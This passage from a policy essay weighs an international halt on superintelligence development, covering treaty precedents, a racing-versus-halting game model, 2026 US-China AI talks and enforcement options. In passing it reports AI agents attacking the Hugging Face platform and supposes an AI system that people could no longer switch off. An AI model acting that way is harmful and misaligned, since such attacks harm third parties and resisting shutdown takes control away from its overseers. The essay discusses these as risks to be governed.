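A halt could also collapse if a country withdraws, a secret project succeeds, or a country outside the agreement catches up. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned the agreement after years of chip production, everyone could start racing at once with a large stock of hardware.

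The rules for withdrawal affect how dangerous a collapse would be. The 2025 draft agreement requires 12 months' notice, which would give the remaining members time to react or persuade the departing country to stay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends only four months, because developers have built a frontier data center in about that time. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, members with a longer notice period might fall behind before they could legally respond. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements used for comparison. The recommendation assumes that members can't reliably prevent or foresee such a build-up, so good chip tracking would make a longer notice period safer.

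Scher and colleagues suggest an internationally supervised project, which could replace the halt without restarting a race between companies or countries. It could also raise its training limits gradually rather than use all the accumulated hardware at once. But whoever controlled the project might gain enormous power.

*AI 2040* would rely more on openness. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that data centers for frontier training would have to publish their training methods, model designs and safety techniques. This would help safety researchers and let rivals check on each other, but it would also help anyone trying to build a strong AI in secret. Under either plan, governments would have to keep monitoring everyone else's chips after development resumed.

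## What do earlier attempts to restrain a technology show?

Governments and scientists have often tried to restrain dangerous technologies. They have almost eliminated the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the Soviet Union secretly broke an international ban on biological weapons for nearly two decades.

Most writers who look to earlier technologies for lessons about AI start with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. The search used nuclear terms, so the number of works doesn't show that nuclear weapons are the best comparison. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which policies would fail for AI.

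### Nuclear weapons

Physicists first tried secrecy. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reports that in 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish an idea for a plutonium bomb. But secrecy didn't stop the Soviet Union, whose spies penetrated the American bomb project. Hatz cites Ord's conclusion that even if security around AI were as strict as the bomb project's, key ideas would leak and rival teams would be close behind.

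In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. The plan drew on an American report that had concluded that inspections alone could never provide security, partly because countries would argue endlessly about which nuclear work was acceptable. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it looked like an attempt to make the American lead permanent, and tested its own bomb in 1949. If a ban on frontier AI training froze an American lead, China might object to it for the same reason.

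The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other members promised not to build any and accepted IAEA inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa secretly built several bombs but later dismantled them. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that countries undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

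Emery-Xu and colleagues think the treaty worked because the United States and the Soviet Union made it a central part of their foreign policy. The two powers protected countries that complied and threatened those that didn't. A small country could therefore give up nuclear weapons and rely on a powerful ally, but the United States and China have no stronger ally to protect them if they give up strong AI.

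Iran shows how an agreement can fail even when inspections work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency can't punish anyone, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The inspectors found that it was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, objecting that the deal was too weak and didn't cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Iran gradually abandoned the limits, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

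The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their own arsenals. Under START I, inspectors could visit the other side's sites, sometimes at short notice, and watch certain missile facilities around the clock. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the two countries could accept limits because each could already retaliate after any attack, so an extra warhead added little. With AI, by contrast, a more capable system might always bring a further advantage.

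These inspections also depended on political relations. Russia stopped inspections under a later treaty, New START, in 2022. It suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of the work in an organisation that supposedly did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

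Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, but about 15 years passed before a senior insider revealed it to the West. This is a bad sign for AI agreements that would rely heavily on whistleblowers, at least in authoritarian countries. However, informers have exposed programmes that official monitoring missed, including Iran's nuclear programme.

The convention's members later discussed adding inspections. The United States rejected one proposed method because it feared exposing companies' commercial secrets, according to Wasil and colleagues. AI companies' secrets are probably at least as valuable, so inspectors would face similar opposition unless they could check a training run without learning much about it.

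The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has much stronger verification. Its inspectors visit chemical plants in member countries and have confirmed the destruction of the stockpiles that members declared. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in 2023. Members can also request challenge inspections, like those in the 2025 draft agreement on AI, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. If governments were equally reluctant to request them under the draft agreement, it would offer much weaker protection against hidden data centers than it appears to.

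Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. Other members suspended some of its rights, which was a mild punishment for a government fighting for survival. Inspections seem to have worked well for destroying declared weapons but less well for stopping a government willing to lie and accept the consequences.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

CFCs were common in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists discovered that they damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase them out. Every member of the UN eventually joined, and production for most uses nearly ended.

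Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals. DuPont, the largest producer, kept many of its customers by selling them the replacements. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join.

Scientists can check compliance with the ban on CFCs by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Inspectors can't detect a secret AI training run this way, so they have to find the computers used for it.

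*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) cites the Montreal Protocol as one precedent for an AI treaty but warns that AI is worth far more than CFCs were. It compares a CFC market of about $10 billion at the time with Nvidia's stock, worth $4 trillion in 2025. This exaggerates the difference, because a company's stock price reflects many years of expected profits. But Anthropic alone now spends almost as much on compute in three months as the whole CFC market was worth, so even after allowing for inflation, AI companies have much more to lose than CFC producers had.

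### Human cloning and germline editing

Scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries then banned reproductive cloning of humans, and in 2005 the UN adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Nobody has produced a verified human clone. But cloning was dangerous and unreliable in animals, and few people wanted to clone humans, so it's hard to say how much of the restraint came from the bans.

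Germline editing changes an embryo's genes, and the resulting person can pass those changes on to children. Many scientists thought it was too early to use it for pregnancies, and Chinese guidelines forbade implanting edited embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A journalist had found the project in a public registry of medical trials, and He Jiankui wanted recognition for it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

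Doctors already had a safer way to prevent the twins' HIV-positive father from passing on the virus. For most inherited diseases, couples can have embryos screened instead of edited. So even with little medical need and almost no profit at stake, one determined scientist was enough to break the norm. The reaction probably deterred others, but someone who kept the work secret might have escaped punishment.

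Emery-Xu and colleagues count gene-edited babies among the failures of self-regulation by scientists. They also describe the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Scientists had paused some of this work before the conference, but they meant the pause to be temporary, and the new rules helped the research continue. Professional norms work less well on people whose rewards, such as profits or military power, come from outside the profession, as they do in much of AI development.

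### Collections of restrained technologies

Two projects have searched more widely for technologies that people could have pursued but didn't. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
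| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, local opposition and political decisions |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion for Covid-19, as well as many lives | Ethics boards and medical norms |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that regulators are often cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful. It also finds that restricting the use of a technology can slow its development. From about 1970, rules and public opposition reduced the number of nuclear power plants built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Such restrictions might slow AI less, because developers can learn a lot by testing systems internally.

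Norms among scientists can also collapse quickly. Climate researchers largely avoided geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold. A similar taboo would be harder to establish in AI, where thousands of people have already built careers.

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is whether anyone could have captured the value it estimated. Releasing a vaccine a month earlier would have saved many lives but might not have earned its manufacturer much more. AI companies and their investors clearly expect to profit from more capable models, so they have a stronger incentive to build them.

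For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint by brainstorming, asking other people and searching published work, then chose promising examples. A collection made this way can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds. AI Impacts still lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons as plausible cases it hasn't investigated.

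Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which need further investigation. He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember dangerous weapons and broken treaties, while unfinished projects leave few records. People may also assume that a project was abandoned because it wouldn't have worked, when the actual reason was fear of the risks or a dispute between officials.

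It's also possible to overcount cases of restraint by including technologies that had practical drawbacks or little use. Maas's examples include electric cars, which lost out to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. But electric cars also had heavy batteries that limited their range. Another example is a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which the physicist Edward Teller proposed but nobody built. It's hard to imagine a military use for such a bomb that smaller ones couldn't serve. We can learn little from such cases about whether people would give up a technology they expected to be extremely useful.

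Maas is cautious about applying the history to AI. Countries and companies have found it easier to abandon projects that had no profitable uses before they were finished, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next one, and many of them are competing.

### Have great powers given up a weapon they couldn't replace?

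Emery-Xu and colleagues make the strongest historical argument against a ban. They looked at 42 arms control agreements and declarations since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They discuss three apparent exceptions in detail.

- **Biological weapons:** They could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts at the time thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to nuclear deterrence.
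- **Nuclear weapons in space:** The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned their deployment, but not their development. The superpowers had largely lost interest in them already.
- **Missile defence:** The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited systems that would not have worked well enough to change the strategic balance. The United States withdrew once the technology looked more promising.

The argument also fits chemical weapons, since the countries with the largest stockpiles had nuclear and conventional weapons as well. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles, but aircraft, submarines and longer-range missiles could reach the same targets. CFCs and cloning aren't important military technologies, so they don't test the claim.

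Nuclear testing is probably the closest to a counterexample. The United States, Russia and China had all stopped announced nuclear test explosions by 1996, which made it harder to develop new kinds of warhead. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of that year has never taken effect. The great powers also kept their existing bombs and could partly replace tests with computer simulations, so in this case too they had a substitute for what they gave up.

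Emery-Xu and colleagues make the related but less convincing claim that great powers have not accepted monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's. In their list of treaties, they describe START I as relying on "national technical means", such as satellites, but Wasil and colleagues describe its on-site inspections. The United States and Russia have also admitted chemical weapons inspectors. So great powers have let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites, though not to enforce a ban on developing something they couldn't replace.

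The best reply to the main finding is that strong AI might not be a useful weapon. Scher argues that a superintelligence that didn't share human goals would kill its builder along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have as much reason to avoid superintelligence as to avoid a germ that would infect its own population. It wouldn't need a substitute, because it could never use superintelligence as a weapon.

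This reply depends on governments sharing Scher's view of the danger, and weaker AI systems would still be useful to them. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, because nobody knows which system would be the first dangerous one. A government might agree that superintelligence would be disastrous but still want to build each new model.

A ban could make restraint easier by letting governments keep their existing models, as both the 2025 draft agreement and the hardwired pause would. Existing models partly substitute for strong AI, much as nuclear weapons did for biological ones. They would satisfy a government that wanted better software for logistics or intelligence, but probably not one that expected strong AI to decide the next war.

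The historical record is also very small. Few military technologies have been both powerful and irreplaceable, and nuclear weapons may be the only clear modern example. Great powers didn't give them up, which is a good reason for doubt, but a single case can't establish a general rule. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that a new kind of technology might lead to new political arrangements, though they warn against assuming that it will.

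### How AI compares with the earlier cases

Five features help to explain why some of these attempts worked better than others.

| Technology | Visible inputs | Number of actors | Commercial value | Ease of copying | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Uranium or plutonium and large plants | A few governments | None for bombs, high for nuclear power | Hard without the material | Protection by an ally, but not for great powers |
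| Biological weapons | Few, because laboratories resemble civilian ones | Governments and possibly small groups | None for weapons, high for biotechnology | Fairly easy for experts | Nuclear weapons |
| Chemical weapons | Some chemicals and plants, many with civilian uses | Governments and some small groups | None for weapons, high for the chemical industry | Fairly easy for experts | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
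| CFCs | Factories, and emissions that scientists can measure | A limited number of producers | About $10 billion | Easy for chemical companies | Other chemicals |
| Human cloning and germline editing | Few, because ordinary laboratories have the equipment | Many laboratories and clinics | Low so far | Fairly easy for experts | Embryo screening for most inherited diseases |
| Frontier AI | Huge numbers of special chips and a lot of power | A few leading developers, but many users | Very high | Hard to train, easy to copy once trained | Existing models for some uses |

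AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its inputs. Chip factories and large data centers are at least as easy to find as many nuclear facilities. But the IAEA has been able to look for much the same materials for decades, because a nuclear bomb needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium however good its design. An AI inspectorate would have to look for smaller and smaller computing clusters as algorithms improved.

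Another advantage is that there are few leading developers. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that most are companies, which have to obey the law in a way that states don't. They also expect governments to become more involved as they recognise AI's military importance, which would make a ban harder to enforce.

Compared with earlier cases, the biggest obstacle to restraining AI is its commercial value. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons let companies keep making medicines and chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol left producers with other products to sell. A ban on frontier training would stop companies from developing the product they have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on. They could still sell access to existing models, so they would lose less than under a ban on all AI.

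Technologies are easier to copy than to invent, which is a reason to act before anyone has built strong AI. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading. Innovation requires skilled people, money and a suitable environment, while imitators already know what works. This applies especially to AI, because a thief can copy a finished model.

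The comparison suggests that the United States and China could restrain other countries more easily than they could restrain themselves. They could use their control of chips to do so, much as the nuclear powers used security guarantees and threats. The precedents also make it plausible that inspectors could monitor large data centers in both countries. But there is no precedent for two rivals giving up a technology that each considers decisive, profitable and impossible to replace.

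A ban on strong AI would also have to meet a higher standard than earlier restrictions did. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with how much people built, so two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can count as a success even though nine countries have nuclear weapons. If a single strong AI could cause a global catastrophe, one violation might make the ban fail.

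## Would governments agree to a halt and enforce it?

A lasting halt would need the agreement of the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies. At the end of 2026 neither government was proposing a halt. Each fears what the other would do with strong AI. Whether that fear rules out an agreement depends on how dangerous each government thinks strong AI is, and on how sure it is that the other would stop too.

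### Racing and halting as a game

Carlsmith's example of two rival countries compared only the chances of human extinction, but governments also care about who wins. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, keeping today's balance of power at 60, losing at 20, and human extinction at 0. It believes that racing has a probability q of causing extinction, whether one country races or both do. If both race and survive, each is equally likely to win.

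Racing while the rival halts is then worth 100 × (1 − q), because winning only counts if there is no catastrophe. The other values follow in the same way:

| What the country does | What its rival does | Value if q is 10% | Value if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 60 | 60 |
| Races | Halts | 90 | 50 |
| Races | Races | 54 | 30 |
| Halts | Races | 18 | 10 |

If the government thinks the danger is 10%, it prefers to race regardless of what its rival does. If the rival halts, the government gets 90 by racing and 60 by halting. If the rival races, it gets 54 by racing and 18 by halting. A rival that thinks the same way will also race, and both will get 54 when they could have had 60 by halting together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to halt is worth little here because each country would gain by breaking it.

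If the government thinks the danger is 50%, its best choice is to do whatever its rival does. If it is sure the rival will halt, it would rather halt too (60 against 50), but it would still rather race than halt alone (30 against 10). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

In this example, the government prefers a mutual halt if the danger is above 40%, because winning alone is then worth less than today's balance of power. If it valued winning at only 70, it would prefer a mutual halt at any danger above about 14%. So a government could be persuaded to stop by convincing it either that the danger is greater or that the prize is smaller.

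The government also has to decide how far to trust its rival. If r is the chance that the rival really halts, halting is the better choice when:

r > 2(1 − q) / 3q

To halt, a government that puts the danger at 50% has to be 67% sure that its rival will halt too. At 60% it has to be 44% sure, and at 80% only 17%. Inspections can provide this confidence, but they would not by themselves persuade a government that puts the danger below 40%, since it would race even if it knew the rival had stopped.

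Both governments have to believe the danger is high enough to justify a halt. If the United States thought the danger was 50% and China thought it was 10%, China would race whatever the United States did, so the United States would race too. Each government also has to know what the other believes, which is difficult when either could exaggerate the danger to make its rival slow down.

American officials often talk as if losing the race were the catastrophe. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). If the government in the example valued losing at 0, the same as extinction, then at a danger of 50% it would have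 to be 71% sure that its rival would halt, up from 67%. The 40% threshold would not change, because the government can't lose if its rival has halted. Fear of losing therefore makes reliable inspections more important, but doesn't rule out a halt.

The values are invented, and people in real governments disagree about all of them. President Trump, for example, seems to put the danger far below any plausible threshold. The US broadcaster VOA reports that he calls AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements".

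### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security advisor at the time, says in the newspaper's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

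The US and China returned to the subject in 2026 because Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue. Bessent said one aim was to keep such models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Two rivals can agree on this much more easily than on limits to themselves, and it fits the nuclear precedent, in which the great powers restrained other countries more than each other.

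In September the United States and China formally set up a dialogue on AI, along with a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it an AI dialogue. Both governments describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

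Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks the US and China would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. These arrangements would also be useful for a ban, since an inspectorate would need technical staff who could talk to each other and companies that report to their governments.

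According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

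At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Xi sounded more willing to cooperate. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that he had urged Trump to work with China to make sure AI "remains under human control". But this doesn't commit China to slowing AI development, and its foreign ministry speaks of promoting that development together with AI governance. Officials expected the two leaders to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

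Scher and colleagues suggested starting with information sharing and adding restrictions later. The dialogue could be such a start, though it has not yet restricted any training runs.

### Bills, appeals and public opinion

In the United States, the proposal closest to a ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry. British lawmakers also have a bill against superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*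 (Perrigo, 2026).

The American bill is unlikely to become law soon. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what AI legislation should contain. The leading proposals are federal safety standards, independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, and transparency rules. Trump could veto a ban, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

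Company leaders want something weaker than a ban. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies mainly on internal and external auditors. Altman and Amodei also spoke to the UN Security Council that month about the dangers of AI. The Council can impose sanctions on most countries, but the United States and China, the two that matter most here, can veto sanctions against themselves.

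Amodei went further on 30 November. He proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. This would slow development, but he still calls a pause or a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be made safe. Sanders replied that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not ease off the accelerator. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

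Scientists and other public figures, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a conditional ban in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked for tools to slow AI down. This was a more modest request, since someone can want such tools without wanting to use them yet.

Public opinion favours caution. In a September poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". They might not all support a ban, especially if they thought China would ignore it, and the poll doesn't show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

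In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least a million dollars, to halt all frontier AI development. Its model is the American nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which had huge public support but never achieved a freeze. That movement may still have pushed the Reagan administration towards arms control talks, and a campaign against AI could have a similar indirect effect.

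### Would it take a disaster?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and reported that the negotiators don't expect a treaty between the United States and China. Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds majority.

A US president can avoid the need for Senate approval by making an agreement less formal than a treaty. The 2015 Iran deal was one, and the next president abandoned it three years later. A halt agreed between Trump and Xi could therefore begin quickly but might not survive a change of president, and Chinese leaders would know this when deciding how much to give up.

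Other specialists are doubtful. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship between the two countries allows. He adds that China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to freeze the race now. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a single arms-control treaty as an unlikely result of the next one or two years of talks. It finds that neither country has the institutions for one. Many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI policy, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and the American evaluation process is voluntary and contested.

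The Harrises think a severe accident, which they call an "AI Chernobyl", could change this. One of their examples is an incident that cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million of them. They would then expect Trump to deal with Xi directly. In terms of the game, such a disaster would sharply raise each government's estimate of the danger and might push both past the threshold at once.

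Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that shocking events have often done more than years of debate to bring governments to an agreement. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, for example, helped to produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty a year later. But even coming close to nuclear war didn't lead to a halt. The treaty banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and both superpowers went on testing underground and building bombs.

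Smaller shocks have not led to limits on development. Mythos led to talks, and the autumn's hotline followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A larger accident could even speed up military work. If it were unclear whether a machine or a foreign government had caused a blackout, for example, countries might blame each other and accelerate their own programs. And if the first major accident involved a system that people could no longer switch off, an agreement would come too late.

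Opinion could also change gradually. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* argues that Americans who are hostile to China come to favour agreements with it once they understand AI's risks, much as earlier hawks accepted arms control with the Soviet Union. It also argues that agreements limited to AI won't be enough without better relations overall. If so, a halt depends on Taiwan and trade as well as on views about AI.

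### Would a halt hand the lead to China?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give the most hostile assessment. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They believe China strongly favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, as Germany did after the First World War. They also say that China invests in AI to pursue aims that conflict with American ones, including the conquest of Taiwan.

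Their legal point is sound and is a good argument against a treaty without inspections. It is weaker against the proposed designs, which give each country inspectors in the other's data centers. Their account of Chinese motives is also hard to reconcile with Sullivan's. If Beijing saw an AI treaty as a trap for America, it would probably have been keener on limits in 2024, but it treated them then as a trap for China. Each country may assume that whatever the other proposes will benefit the country proposing it.

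Seth Center, who led the American delegation at the 2024 talks, describes a subtler danger in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). Chinese leaders can see that Americans are turning against data centers and that American companies are calling their own systems unsafe. They might take this as a warning about Chinese models, which are only a few months behind, or they might sell those models around the world while the United States agonises. Center also notes that, since 2024, more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks seriously and the leadership speaks about them a little more openly.

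The think tank R Street accepts talks between the United States and China but opposes binding commitments or "verifiable metrics". Its *AI Dialogue with China* warns against restraining American progress when a competitor might not reciprocate. But a country would use verifiable metrics to find out whether its competitor was reciprocating. Refusing them makes much more sense for someone who never wants a halt than for someone worried only about Chinese cheating.

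A treaty could also break down within China even if nobody planned to cheat. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an international agreement to prevent superintelligence. *Local detours on a narrow path* concludes that this plan would probably run into difficulties in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work.

Some critics would oppose a halt even if everyone complied, because it would delay the benefits of strong AI. Whether they are right depends largely on the size of the danger, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. If strong AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean the deaths of 0.75% of the world's population. Even counting only people alive today, a halt would then save more lives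 than the delay took if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points for each year it lasted. If strong AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, 0.075 points a year would be enough.

A ten-year halt would therefore have to reduce the risk by between 0.75 and 7.5 percentage points. Amodei has said there is a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Someone who agreed, and who thought ten years of research would remove a third of that danger, could accept the delay even at the higher figure. Someone who put the danger at 1% could accept it only on the assumption that gives the lower figure. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for a halt if the alternative is extinction. It also leaves out the ways AI might improve lives without lengthening them, which would weaken that case.

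### What to do about states that refuse

Suppose the United States and China agreed to halt. They would still have to deal with countries that stayed outside or broke the rules.

Export controls are the mildest tool and already exist. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy, and it requires a licence. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on data centers abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These rules are meant to protect an American lead, but officials could apply similar ones to any country that refused to join a halt. Most countries would have no other source of advanced chips.

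Such controls become less effective the longer a country has to prepare for them. Bessent says China is ordering few H200s because it is trying to build its own chip industry, although he thinks it is probably many years behind. The controls also make an agreement harder to reach. The Chinese delegation complained about them in 2024, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests keeping them out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere. Leaving them out may work for negotiating a hotline, but not for a halt that governments enforce through chips. The United States could instead include chips in the deal. Under the 2025 draft agreement, members could normally sell them to each other, so China would have something to gain by joining.

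Trade and financial sanctions work best against countries that can't retaliate. China processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. If China left the agreement, sanctions would hurt the countries imposing them as well as China.

The draft agreement sets out escalating responses to any state, member or not, that appears to be building superintelligence. Other governments would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, they could take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks on the project to seizing its chips and, ultimately, destroying its facilities by military force. Force would have to be a last resort, proportionate to the danger, and aimed only at the AI project. Governments could not use it to seize territory or overthrow a regime. In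 an emergency, they could skip the earlier steps.

These measures are plausible against a small country with one large data center, but much less so against a nuclear power. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other would probably restart its own programme, and fear of that response would be the main reason for both to comply. Governments could also act on bad intelligence, as the United States and its allies did when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed. A data center is easier than a missile to confuse with something harmless.

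### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way for countries to restrain their rivals without a treaty. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to get a decisive lead in AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt, and because every country knows this, none of them tries. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer, and in November 2026 he warned that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly superior superintelligence.

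The threatened sabotage would escalate in stages:

1. Spies find out what the rival's AI project is doing.
2. Agents or hackers covertly damage it, for instance by corrupting a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centers or their power supply.
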